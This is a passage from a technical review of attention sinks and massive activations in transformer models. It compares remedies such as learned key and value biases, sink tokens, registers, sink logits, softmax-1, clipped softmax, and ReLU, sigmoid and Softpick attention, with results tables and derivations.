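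The key can be very simple. Gu and colleagues let the model learn only one of the 96 entries of $k'$ in each head and fixed the rest at zero, which added only 80 learned numbers to the whole model. Even so, 32% of heads had a sink on the slot, and the share with a sink on the first token fell to 4.7%. With 64 learnable entries, the shares were 69% and 0.04%. The share with a sink on the slot did not rise steadily in between, dipping to 23% at 16 entries.

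This fits the geometry of ordinary sinks, whose keys lie in one or two dimensions separate from the other keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that both sinks and massive activations grew steadily stronger as they raised the number of dimensions per head from 8 to 128. They argue that larger heads have more room to keep the sink's key separate from the others. A learned $k'$ can point in a separate direction without the unusual hidden state that a real token must first acquire.

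Sharing the biases between heads makes them less effective at preventing sinks. When all heads in a layer used the same $k'$ and $v'$, the proportion of heads with a sink on the first token rose from 0.04% to 12.44%. With a shared key and a value of zero, it was 0.23%. A plausible reason is that a value of zero works for any head that should add nothing to the output, while one learned value can't suit all of these heads. This could matter for models in which several heads share keys and values to save memory, although Gu and colleagues did not test that layout.

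### The failure in LLaMA-1B

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested whether the biases also work in a larger, more modern model. They trained GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens and confirmed the earlier finding that the biases reduced the massive activations and the slot drew a large share of attention across the layers. They then trained a LLaMA-style model with one billion parameters and 16 layers on 100 billion tokens. In that model, the biases did not lower the peak activation, which was 1,416 without them and 1,512 with them.

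Every training document began with a beginning-of-sequence token, and in the standard model attention concentrated on this token in all layers. With the learned biases, attention went to the bias slot in layers 3 to 6 and returned to the beginning-of-sequence token in later layers, so the token kept its role in most of the network.

Without the token in the test input, attention in the standard LLaMA-1B becomes less concentrated and splits between the first word and the full stop. In GPT-2, where the token matters less, the biases have a similar effect with and without it.

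The token has a more drastic effect in some of Google's Gemma models. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when they included the token. Omitting it isn't a remedy, however, because doing so raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.4 to about 311 million for Gemma-7B and from 8 to 57 for Gemma-2-2B.

### Combining the biases with weight rescaling

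The same researchers obtained a better result by also limiting the size of the weights. They had introduced the method, target variance rescaling, in an earlier paper, *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (Owen, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). During training, it repeatedly resets the spread of each layer's weights to a chosen value:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{W-\mu(W)}{\sigma(W)}\,\sigma_{\mathrm{target}} + \mu(W)$$

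Here $\mu(W)$ and $\sigma(W)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries in a weight matrix $W$. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation has grown to 0.03, rescaling to a target standard deviation of 0.01 divides every weight by three and keeps their proportions the same. Owen and colleagues used this target in LLaMA-1B.

| LLaMA-1B version | Largest value | Median | Largest ÷ median | Mean accuracy on seven benchmarks |
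|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Key and value biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| Both | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |

With both the biases and weight rescaling, the largest value was 158, only 226 times the median, so the model no longer met the definition of massive activations. Weight rescaling alone accounted for most of the drop in the largest value, but it also lowered the median, so the model still met the definition. Attention concentrated in the same way as with the biases alone, so the combination removed the massive activations but not the sinks.

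These figures also make it less clear that the biases alone failed. Owen and colleagues count that model as a failure, and its peak did not fall. But its median was nearly four times as high, and if both figures describe the same layer, the ratio of peak to median is 488, well below their threshold of 1,000. An engineer concerned with the range of values would still call the model a failure, since 1,512 is as hard to store in 8-bit numbers as 1,416.

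The reason weight rescaling helps is less certain. An and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, unusually large weights in the last matrix of certain feed-forward blocks feed the dimensions that carry massive activations. Keeping the weights smaller may therefore limit how large those activations grow. If so, rescaling would complement the biases, which address the heads' need for a sink, and this would explain why the two together leave a lower peak activation than either does alone.

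### Why the results might disagree

Gu and colleagues also used LLaMA-style models, in which the biases removed both the sink on the first token and the massive activations. Like LLaMA-1B, these models have rotary position encoding, RMSNorm and the gated feed-forward blocks that produce sudden large values, so the architecture alone can't explain the failure in LLaMA-1B.

The beginning-of-sequence token may partly explain why the biases work in some models and not in others. In the setup of Gu and colleagues, a training text could begin in the middle of a document, so its first token was often an arbitrary word. A token that is always the same makes a better sink. When they fixed the first token during training, 74% of heads had a sink on it, about as many as used the learned key. A model that has both a fixed token and a learned key may use either one as its sink. But the token can't be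 the whole explanation, because Owen and colleagues trained their GPT-2 with the same kind of token and the biases still worked.

Model size and length of training could also explain the difference. LLaMA-1B has about 13 times as many non-embedding parameters as the models of Gu and colleagues, and it was trained on about five times as many tokens, counting repeats. Perhaps the slot is enough early in training or in a shallow network, but the later layers of a larger network learn to attend more to a token, whose hidden state can change from layer to layer. This is conjecture, because neither group varied model size while keeping the rest of the setup the same.

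Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how massive activations were measured. Gu and colleagues divided the norm of the first token's hidden state by the average norm of the others, on texts without a beginning-of-sequence token. Owen and colleagues recorded the largest single value and plotted it for one short sentence with that token. In their model with biases, the largest value stayed the same while the typical value rose almost fourfold. The ratio used by Gu and colleagues would probably have fallen by a similar factor, which would have looked like a partial success.

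A change in attention also doesn't prove a change in activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a modified attention mask that produced a stronger sink on the first position than in the standard model, but much smaller hidden states. Gu and colleagues measured both, so this doesn't undermine their result, but the return of attention to the beginning-of-sequence token in LLaMA-1B can't by itself account for the peak of 1,512.

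Finally, the two groups used different learning rates and training data. They may also have implemented the biases differently, for example in how they applied the rotation to $k'$. A direct test would train the 60-million-parameter model and LLaMA-1B on the same data, each with and without a beginning-of-sequence token. If the biases failed only in the larger model with the token, that would suggest size and the token interact. If they failed in the larger model either way, size or depth would be the more likely cause.

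## Adding a learned sink token or a sink logit

Key and value biases give every head its own slot for surplus attention. A learned sink token is a simpler way to provide a slot. It is one trainable token at the start of every text, and it leaves the attention formula unchanged. With a sink logit, each head learns only the slot's score, a single number that adds a term to the softmax denominator and has no value vector.

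### Sink tokens and very long texts

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) proposed the sink token for models that run continuously, such as a chatbot in a day-long conversation. Such a model can't keep the keys and values of every past token in memory, and caching only the most recent ones fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. With a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens, LLaMA2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. When the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters.

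In the three-token example from the first section, if the program deletes the sink from the cache, each of the three irrelevant tokens gets a third of the attention and the noise returns at full strength.

StreamingLLM, Xiao and colleagues' method for existing models, permanently keeps the first four tokens alongside a moving window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their position in the cache instead of in the text, so the distances between tokens stay within the range used in training. Perplexity remained stable over 4 million tokens in models from four families, and generation was up to 22.2 times faster per token than recomputing the window for each new token. The model can no longer use text that has left the window, so the method doesn't extend its memory.

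Existing models need several initial tokens as attention sinks. LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training texts don't all start with the same token. Meta added LLaMA2's beginning-of-sequence token before cutting the text into training chunks, so most chunks start with an arbitrary token. If so, one trainable token at the start of every training sample should be enough.

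To test this, they trained three models with 160 million parameters: a standard one, one with a learned sink token, and one with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator. They measured each model's perplexity on one book with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Initial tokens kept in the cache | Standard | Extra 1 in the denominator | Learned sink token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.87 | 29,214 | 1,235 |
| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
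| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

In the last column, the first token kept is the sink token. No other initial tokens were needed, although the standard model with one initial token was less than half a point worse. The sink token did not visibly harm ordinary performance. Accuracy on the harder ARC science questions was 19.6% with it and 18.6% without it, and on the easier ones 45.6% and 45.2%.

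The model with a sink token also depends on it more than the standard model depends on its initial tokens. Without any initial tokens, its perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the standard model. Its attention maps showed heads attending to the sink token in every layer, including the lowest layers, where the standard model mostly attends to nearby words. A program that runs such a model must therefore always keep the sink token in the cache.

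### Why massive activations remain

In the earlier experiments, models with a sink token kept their massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-2 has massive activations only on the starting token. When a sink token is added, it becomes the starting token, so it presumably carries the massive activations, as it did in the small models of Gu and colleagues.

A sink token at the front can attend only to itself, so its hidden state, keys and values in each layer are the same for every text. Every head therefore gets a constant key and a constant value, as it would with learned biases. In GPT-2, training can set the 18,432 numbers in those biases directly, so the learned keys don't depend on a hidden state. A sink token adds only 768 numbers, from which the network has to compute a suitable key for every head. Each key comes from the token's normalized hidden state,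 so that state has to differ from the other tokens' states in layer after layer. A standard model creates this difference with massive activations, and a model with a sink token still has to create it.

Moving the massive activations onto a known token could still help with low-precision arithmetic. An engineer can compute the token's keys and values once in high precision and store them, so the low-precision model never has to process the token. This works only if no other token has massive activations.

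### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually has no causal mask, so no patch has the special position that the first token has in a language model. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that about 2% of the patches in a large DINOv2 model had hidden states with norms roughly ten times as large as the rest. These patches were mostly in uniform background areas and closely resembled their neighbours.

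Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of single patches to see what information they contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position in 41.7% of cases from ordinary hidden states and 22.8% from long ones. But the long hidden states were much better for recognizing the whole image. Classifiers using them identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They added trainable tokens, called registers, for this purpose and discarded them at the output.

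One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps, and the main experiments used four. With registers, DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its segmentation score rose from 46.6 to 47.9. Its largest gain was in finding objects without labels, from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset. On the same task, the score of OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

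Adding registers removed the outlying tokens only from the image patches, although Darcet and colleagues write that they vanished from the sequence entirely. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in register 3, one of the four. In the last layer, the token that summarizes the image for classification gave most of its attention to that register.

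They also tested whether registers store information about the image. In four models, they replaced every register's hidden state in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which removed anything specific to the current image. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, staying at 87.0% in the largest model and falling from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest. For classification, the registers therefore work as constants, much like key and value biases. The test didn't cover segmentation or object discovery, so registers may still hold information that these tasks use.

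*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) further supports the view that registers are constants. In a DINOv2 model with four trained registers, a single constructed token approximated what all four added to the other tokens in the final attention layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.834. The paper suggests that registers may mainly serve to hold large activations. Registers are becoming a standard component, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four in every model. It also gives registers and patches different positional rotations, because leaving the registers unrotated makes their similarity to a patch depend on where the patch is.

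### Meta tokens in Hymba

Hymba (Dong, Fu et al., 2024), a family of small language models from NVIDIA, puts 128 trainable "meta tokens" in front of every text. Each layer combines attention heads with state space heads, which summarize the preceding text in a fixed-size memory. Most layers limit attention to a window of recent tokens, but every later token can still attend to the meta tokens.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 300 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens:

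| | Without meta tokens | With meta tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning accuracy | 45.16% | 45.59% |
| Recall accuracy | 48.04% | 51.79% |
| Tokens per second | 2,756.5 | 2,695.8 |
| Cache size | 39.4 MB | 40.0 MB |

Recall, the ability to retrieve information from earlier in the text, improved by almost four percentage points, while speed fell by about 2%. Giving heads a sink probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. In the last layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Hymba, attention went to different meta tokens for articles, mathematics problems and computer code, which wouldn't be expected if the tokens were only sinks. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that the tokens also store general knowledge. The comparison is between 128 tokens and none, so it can't separate the effect of stored knowledge from that of the sink. A model with one meta token would show how much the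 sink contributes.

### Adding 1 to the denominator

The extra 1 that Xiao and colleagues tested comes from a blog post. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, proposed it so that a head with nothing to add could output almost nothing. Later papers call the modified function softmax-1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Three irrelevant tokens with scores of −10 now get weights of about 0.00005 each instead of one third, so the head's output is close to zero. The ratios between the tokens' weights don't change. Since $e^0 = 1$, the formula is equivalent to adding a token whose score is always 0 and whose value vector is zero.

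Miller expected his change to eliminate the outlier activations that make models hard to compress, but he ran no experiments and invited readers to test it. The results so far are mixed. In Xiao and colleagues' streaming test, the softmax-1 model still relied on the initial tokens and needed four of them to match the model with a sink token. With no initial tokens in the cache, it did far worse than the standard model, which is hard to explain if the extra 1 had taken over the role of the sink.

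*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2024) found a much larger effect on attention. The share of attention on the first token was 46% in a GPT-2 model trained with ordinary softmax and 4% in one that differed only in using softmax-1. The two experiments measure different things, however. A model can give the first token little attention on average and still fail if that token is deleted, because a few heads may depend on it.

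### Separating the softmax from the optimizer

Kaul and colleagues combined softmax-1 with a new training algorithm, OrthoAdam. They too attribute large values in single dimensions to Adam's rescaling. OrthoAdam rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's calculation, and rotates the resulting update back, so the rescaling no longer favours individual dimensions of the hidden state.

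Their main results use both changes, but they also trained several smaller models with each change separately. The second column below shows how often the first token received the most attention, across all heads and query positions. The peaks are averages of each layer's largest value.

| Model and change | First token most attended | Peak on first token | Peak on other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
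| GPT-2, 60 million parameters | 48.9% | 1,856 | 267 | 31.9 |
| with softmax-1 | 2.1% | 305 | 259 | 31.6 |
| with OrthoAdam | 36.5% | 1,420 | 115 | 32.4 |
| with both | 1.9% | 93 | 88 | 31.8 |
| LLaMA2 design, 130 million parameters | 10.5% | 4,623 | 1,627 | 17.4 |
| with softmax-1 | 1.6% | 1,340 | 1,229 | 17.2 |
| with OrthoAdam | 10.3% | 4,686 | 1,629 | 17.4 |
| with both | 1.7% | 161 | 157 | 17.3 |

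Softmax-1 accounts for nearly all of the change in attention. In GPT-2, it also cut the first token's peak activation sixfold but hardly affected the other tokens, while OrthoAdam mostly lowered the peak on the other tokens. After softmax-1, the first token's peak was close to that of the other tokens in both models. This suggests that softmax-1 removed most of the first token's excess activation, and that the remaining large values were mainly residual sinks.

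Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outlying activations are unrelated and need separate solutions. Their results support this for activations that are large on all tokens, but not for those on the first token, which fell sharply when only the softmax changed. The effects of softmax-1 and OrthoAdam also depend on each other. In the LLaMA2 design, OrthoAdam did not reduce the peaks by itself, but it reduced them about eightfold when added to softmax-1.

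All the models in the table also use a version of RMSNorm with one learned scale for the whole vector instead of one per dimension. In a shorter test on a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, softmax-1 and OrthoAdam together gave a peak of 43.5 with the single scale and 737 with a scale per dimension. Copying only the softmax and the optimizer is therefore unlikely to reproduce the low peaks in the table.

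Sun, Chen and colleagues tried adding a key and value fixed at zero in GPT-2, which is mathematically the same as softmax-1, and reported that massive activations still formed. Kaul and colleagues' model with softmax-1 alone also kept activations in the hundreds. The two groups may have seen similar remaining values and classified them differently, but their training setups also differed.

### The sink logit as a gate

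A sink logit lets each head learn the score of the empty slot, which softmax-1 fixes at 0. OpenAI uses sink logits in gpt-oss, its two open models from 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the sink logit as a learned bias in the softmax denominator that lets a head give no attention to any token. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so sink logits account for only 2,304 of its 116.8 billion parameters. The card's description of the architecture doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without sink logits.

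With a sink logit $b$, the head's output for token $i$ is

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}v_j}{e^b+\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Multiplying and dividing by $\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}$ separates this into the ordinary attention output $\bar o_i$ and a factor $g_i$:

$$o_i = g_i\,\bar o_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}}{e^b+\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Now let $L_i = \log\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}$, a quantity known as the logsumexp of the scores. It is close to the highest score when one token stands out, and it also grows with the number of tokens. Substituting $e^{L_i}$ for the sum and dividing the top and bottom by it gives

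$$g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-L_i}} = \sigma(L_i-b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A sink logit is therefore a gate on the head's output. It opens when the keys match the query well enough for $L_i$ to exceed $b$, and it is half open when the two are equal. An output gate, by comparison, computes its factor from the current token's hidden state without regard to how well the keys match.

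The derivation also shows that a sink logit is less flexible than a key bias. It has no value vector, though this should matter little if Gu and colleagues are right that sinks only store surplus attention. It also sets a single threshold per head, whereas a learned key has a different score for each query, so the threshold can vary from token to token. No experiment described so far compares the two directly.

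Suppose a head has a sink logit of 8, and irrelevant tokens have a score of 0. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, a context of 1,000 irrelevant tokens gives a factor of 1,000/3,981, or 0.25. If one of those tokens has a score of 9 instead, it adds about 8,103 to the sum, which raises the factor to 0.75. The gate therefore stays mostly closed unless a token matches. With softmax-1, the factor for 1,000 irrelevant tokens at score 0 would be 0.999, and all 1,000 scores would have to fall to about −8 to bring it down to 0.25.

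The same sink logit works less well in a longer context:

| Tokens in context | Factor if all scores are 0 | Factor if one score is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 131,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At 10,000 tokens, the irrelevant tokens together open the gate slightly more than a single strong match did among 1,000 tokens. Every tenfold increase in context adds $\ln 10$, about 2.3, to $L_i$ if the scores stay the same, and the sink logit can't rise by the same amount because it is fixed after training. The head can compensate only if its queries and keys give irrelevant tokens lower scores in longer texts. A sink token or a learned key has the same problem if its score stays constant as the context grows.

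This affects only half of the layers in gpt-oss, which alternates between layers that attend to all earlier tokens (up to 131,072) and layers that attend to a window of 128. In a windowed layer, the sum never has more than 128 terms, so a sink logit that suppresses irrelevant tokens in a short text works equally well in a long one.

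## Clipping or replacing the softmax

A sink logit only adds one term to the softmax denominator. Researchers have also changed the function itself, so that a head can give every token a weight of zero and does not have to place surplus attention somewhere. This work began in 2023, when Bondarenko and colleagues tested a clipped softmax and an early output gate to make models easier to run with 8-bit numbers.

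### Clipped softmax

If a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by $g$, softmax gives the lower-scoring one a weight of $1/(1+e^{g})$. This weight is a thousandth when the gap is 6.9 and a millionth when it is 13.8. Each further thousandfold reduction requires the gap to grow by another 6.9, and the weight would be exactly zero only if the gap were infinite.

The clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever sticks out:

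$$\alpha = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, a softmax weight $p$ becomes $1.03p - 0.03$, or zero if that is negative. Every weight below $0.03/1.03$, about 0.029, becomes zero, while a weight of 0.5 drops to 0.485. In the two-token case, a logit gap of about 3.5 is now enough to make the smaller weight zero. In a text of 128 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.0078, so all the weights become zero and the head outputs zero without needing a sink. A clipped weight also passes no gradient back, so training stops widening the gap.

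In BERT-base, with 109 million parameters and texts of up to 128 tokens, stretching only the lower end to −0.03 cut the peak from 735 to 20, while stretching only the upper end to 1.03 left it almost unchanged at 741. The lower end also has to be stretched far enough. At −0.003 the peak was still 688, probably because the cut-off was then less than half of 0.0078, the weight each token gets when attention is spread evenly over 128 tokens, so a head could not bring all its weights to zero by spreading its attention. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest setting the lower end to $\gamma = -a/T$ for texts of $T$ tokens. In a six-layer BERT, values of $a$ between 2 and 4 worked for lengths from 32 to 256.

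### Results in three kinds of model

The early gate passes each head's share of the token's hidden state through a small learned function and a sigmoid, then multiplies that head's output by the result. Its simplest form adds less than 0.009% to BERT's parameters.

Bondarenko and colleagues trained each design with two seeds in BERT, OPT (a decoder model from Meta in which, as in LLaMA, tokens cannot attend to later tokens) and a small vision transformer. They measured peaks in the output of the attention layers, so their numbers are not comparable with peaks in the residual stream. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. For the 8-bit results, they converted both weights and activations to 8 bits after training.

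| Model and attention | Peak | Kurtosis | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109 million parameters (perplexity) | 735 | 3,076 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| with clipped softmax | 21.5 | 80 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| with gate | 39.2 | 201 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125 million (perplexity) | 87.7 | 2,080 | 15.96 | 39.5 |
| with clipped softmax | 63.2 | 19,727 | 16.29 | 37.2 |
| with gate | 8.7 | 18.9 | 15.55 | 16.0 |
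| Vision transformer, 22 million (accuracy) | 359 | 1,018 | 80.75% | 69.2% |
| with clipped softmax | 69.3 | 25.6 | 80.24% | 78.7% |
| with gate | 86.0 | 23.4 | 80.62% | 79.2% |

In BERT, both changes restored the 8-bit model's performance, and clipping worked slightly better. In OPT, clipping lowered the peak activation by about a quarter, but kurtosis rose more than ninefold and the 8-bit model still performed poorly. None of five settings of $\gamma$ gave an 8-bit perplexity clearly below that of the standard model. The gate worked in OPT and also helped in larger versions. In the version with 1.3 billion parameters, it lowered the peak from 428 to 67 and the 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, compared with 12.2 at full precision.

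All three OPT models in the table were trained with weight decay on the learned scales in their normalization layers. This setting alone made a large difference. Without it, the standard model had a higher peak of 340 but a better 8-bit perplexity of 21.2. The paper's summary compares the clipped and gated models with this version of the standard model, which overstates how much they lowered the peak. Normalization also had a large effect on the standard vision transformer. Adding a normalization layer after the first layer cut its peak to 81 and raised its 8-bit accuracy to 79.6%. Clipping and gating then improved accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

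Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for the failure in OPT. One possible cause is the causal mask. A BERT token can attend to the whole text, but the tenth token in OPT can attend to only ten tokens, so spreading its attention evenly gives each a weight of 0.1. With the setting in the table, the cut-off was about 0.023, so the first 43 positions could not bring every attention weight to zero by spreading their attention and may still have needed a sink.

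### What the necessity theorem requires

Ran-Milo's theorem on the trigger task, described in the first section, helps identify which other functions could work. Under its one-layer version, for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every softmax model with a worst-case error below $\eta$ gives the first token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

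The theorem assumes fixed labels for the first token and the trigger, an attention-only model (no feed-forward blocks), and token content drawn from a continuous distribution with bounded density. The proof by contradiction needs two tokens that differ clearly in one dimension among those whose value vectors shrink almost to zero, and the bounded density guarantees that such a pair exists.

From the attention function itself, the proof needs only two properties:

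- **The weights have a minimum total.** Their sum never falls below some positive constant.
- **Extra tokens never help.** Adding a token to the text never raises the weight of a token already there.

The theorem can therefore still apply to a function that can give single tokens a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax, an older alternative to softmax, sets low weights to zero but makes the rest sum to 1, so it has both properties. The clipped softmax lacks the first property because all its weights can be zero at once.

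The theorem doesn't determine what training will produce for functions outside these conditions, so a model may still develop a sink when the function doesn't require one. The theorem also covers only attention weights, so it doesn't establish that massive activations are necessary.

### ReLU attention

The simplest way to drop the minimum total is to replace the exponential with ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In Ran-Milo's version,

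$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, s_{ij})}{\max(i-1,\,1)}$$

ReLU attention with weights divided by length solves the trigger task exactly. If the trigger's query scores 1 against every token except the first, and all other scores are 0, then the trigger at position $i$ gives each of the $i-1$ tokens after the first a weight of $1/(i-1)$ and outputs their average. Every other position outputs zero. The division is necessary because ReLU computes each weight independently of the others, so without it, repeating the text would double the output.

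Trained models learned solutions of this kind. On sequences of 16 tokens, one-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on the first token at positions without a trigger, while one-layer ReLU models put almost none there. ReLU models with two layers of two heads and four layers of four heads also put almost none there. These are toy models, and one head in the largest softmax model also had no sink.

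*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that switching from softmax to ReLU attention removed the unusually large norms in the residual stream. Switching the optimizer from Adam to plain gradient descent also removed them, but the attention sinks remained, so in that experiment sinks could form without the large norms.

### Sigmoid attention

A sigmoid gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other tokens' scores:

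$$\alpha_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij} + b)$$

At the start of training the scores are close to 0. Without the bias $b$, every weight is then about 0.5, and the weights over 4,096 tokens sum to about 2,048. Softmax would give each token a weight of about 1/4,096, so the head's output is about 2,048 times as long as it would be with softmax.

*Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) derives a bias $b$, added to every score, that keeps the sum of the attention weights near 1. The sum increases with $b$, so exactly one value of $b$ makes it equal to 1. If all $n$ scores lie between $m$ and $M$, this value is between $-\log(n-1)-M$ and $-\log(n-1)-m$. For long texts the logarithm dominates, and the paper uses $b = -\log n$. If every score is 0, each weight is then $1/(n+1)$, and the total is just under 1.

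This bias sets only the initial sum of a head's attention weights, which can then change. If the head lowers all 4,096 scores to −5, the sum drops from about 1 to 0.007, whereas softmax weights would still sum to 1.

Gu and colleagues trained models with sigmoid attention and no such bias. The attention weights no longer sum to 1, so the researchers divided each weight by the total before computing the sink ratio. This way, a head with low weights overall could still count as having a sink.

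| Model and attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters, softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum of the weights | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| 1 billion parameters, softmax | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid | 2.46% | 3.10 |

The sigmoid models had no massive activations at either size. The third row uses the same sigmoid and differs only in normalizing the weights to sum to 1. With that change, the sink came back in more heads than with softmax. This is expected from the theorem, because the normalized sigmoid has both of the properties it concerns.

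Loss fell by 0.03 in the small model but rose by 0.03 in the large one, which corresponds to a perplexity about 3% higher. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) also got mixed results in models with 340 million parameters. Sigmoid attention raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 25.8 to 26.7 but lowered it from 38.0 to 36.8 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

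### Softpick

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, kept a denominator but let negative scores produce a weight of zero:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\,e^{s_{ij}}-1)}{\sum_{k\le i}\left|e^{s_{ik}}-1\right|}$$

Three irrelevant tokens with scores of −10 get a weight of exactly zero. If a fourth token scores 3, its numerator is 19.1. Each of the other three adds almost 1 to the denominator, so the fourth token's weight is 19.1/22.1, or 0.86.

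Zuhri and colleagues added the absolute value to the denominator after an earlier version failed. That version used the same rectified term in the numerator and denominator, so the positive weights always summed to 1. Negative scores then had no effect on the output and received no gradient. Its loss became worse than softmax's in longer training, and sinks still formed. The theorem doesn't cover this version, which can output zero when all scores are negative, so a function outside the theorem can still produce sinks.

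They trained LLaMA-style models of two sizes with softmax and with Softpick:

| | 340 million, softmax | 340 million, Softpick | 1.8 billion, softmax | 1.8 billion, Softpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 52 billion | 52 billion | 104 billion | 104 billion |
| Heads with a sink | 63.41% | 0.00% | 14.96% | 0.00% |
| Kurtosis of hidden states | 33,511 | 341 | 74,457 | 2,193 |
| Attention weights that are exactly zero | 4.53% | 99.34% | 4.28% | 95.63% |

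In the smaller model, the largest absolute value in the hidden states fell from 240 to 45, and the remaining extremes were in the last layer. The 0% sink ratio is slightly uncertain because Zuhri and colleagues applied the threshold of 0.3 to the raw weights. A head whose weights sum to only 0.2 can't exceed that threshold, even if all its weight goes to the first token. Dividing by the total, as Gu and colleagues did, would have detected such a head. The smaller hidden-state values still make a large undetected sink unlikely.

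Softpick's main drawback is its higher training loss. Its final loss was only 0.004 above softmax's at 340 million parameters, but 0.12 above at 1.8 billion, equivalent to a perplexity about 13% higher. Zuhri and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both designs and did not search for better ones for Softpick.

They offer two explanations. First, irrelevant tokens dilute relevant ones. In the example above, having 1,000 irrelevant tokens instead of three would reduce the fourth token's weight from 0.86 to 0.02. Second, many heads stop working. They call a head dead if its output is practically zero for at least 95% of tokens. In the larger model, 42.9% of heads were dead after 10,000 steps and 20.9% at the end of training, compared with 17.2% and 9.1% in the smaller one.

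The gradient formula shows how a head can get stuck. When all scores for a query are negative, all weights are zero, and so are the gradients for the queries, keys and values at that position. The absolute value therefore helps only if at least one score is positive. A stuck head can recover only if its inputs change as other parts of the network learn, or if something else, such as weight decay, changes its matrices.

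A dead head may still be useful if it responds only to rare tokens. Zuhri and colleagues tested this by setting the output of all dead heads to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 26.5 to 65.4 in the smaller model, so its dead heads mattered. In the larger model, where about a fifth of the heads were dead, perplexity rose only from 20.9 to 21.5, so those heads were contributing almost nothing.

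### Elastic-Softmax

Elastic-Softmax, which Fu and colleagues proposed, resembles the clipped softmax but adjusts the cut-off to the number of tokens that a query can attend to:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \max\!\left(0,\ \mathrm{softmax}(s_i)_j + \frac{\tau}{i}\right)$$

Each head learns its own $\tau$, which starts at −1. Token $i$ can attend to $i$ tokens, so uniform attention gives each a weight of $1/i$, and subtracting $1/i$ leaves zero. A head that attends uniformly therefore outputs zero at every position, which a fixed cut-off can't achieve in a causal model.

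The first token attends only to itself, with a weight of 1. When $\tau = -1$, the formula reduces this weight to zero, so attention adds nothing to the token's hidden state. If Sun, Canziani and colleagues are right that attention to itself pushes the first token towards massive activations, Elastic-Softmax might weaken that step directly. This is an inference from the formula that Fu and colleagues didn't test. They did find less excessive variance in the initial tokens, but variance is a looser measure than peak activation.

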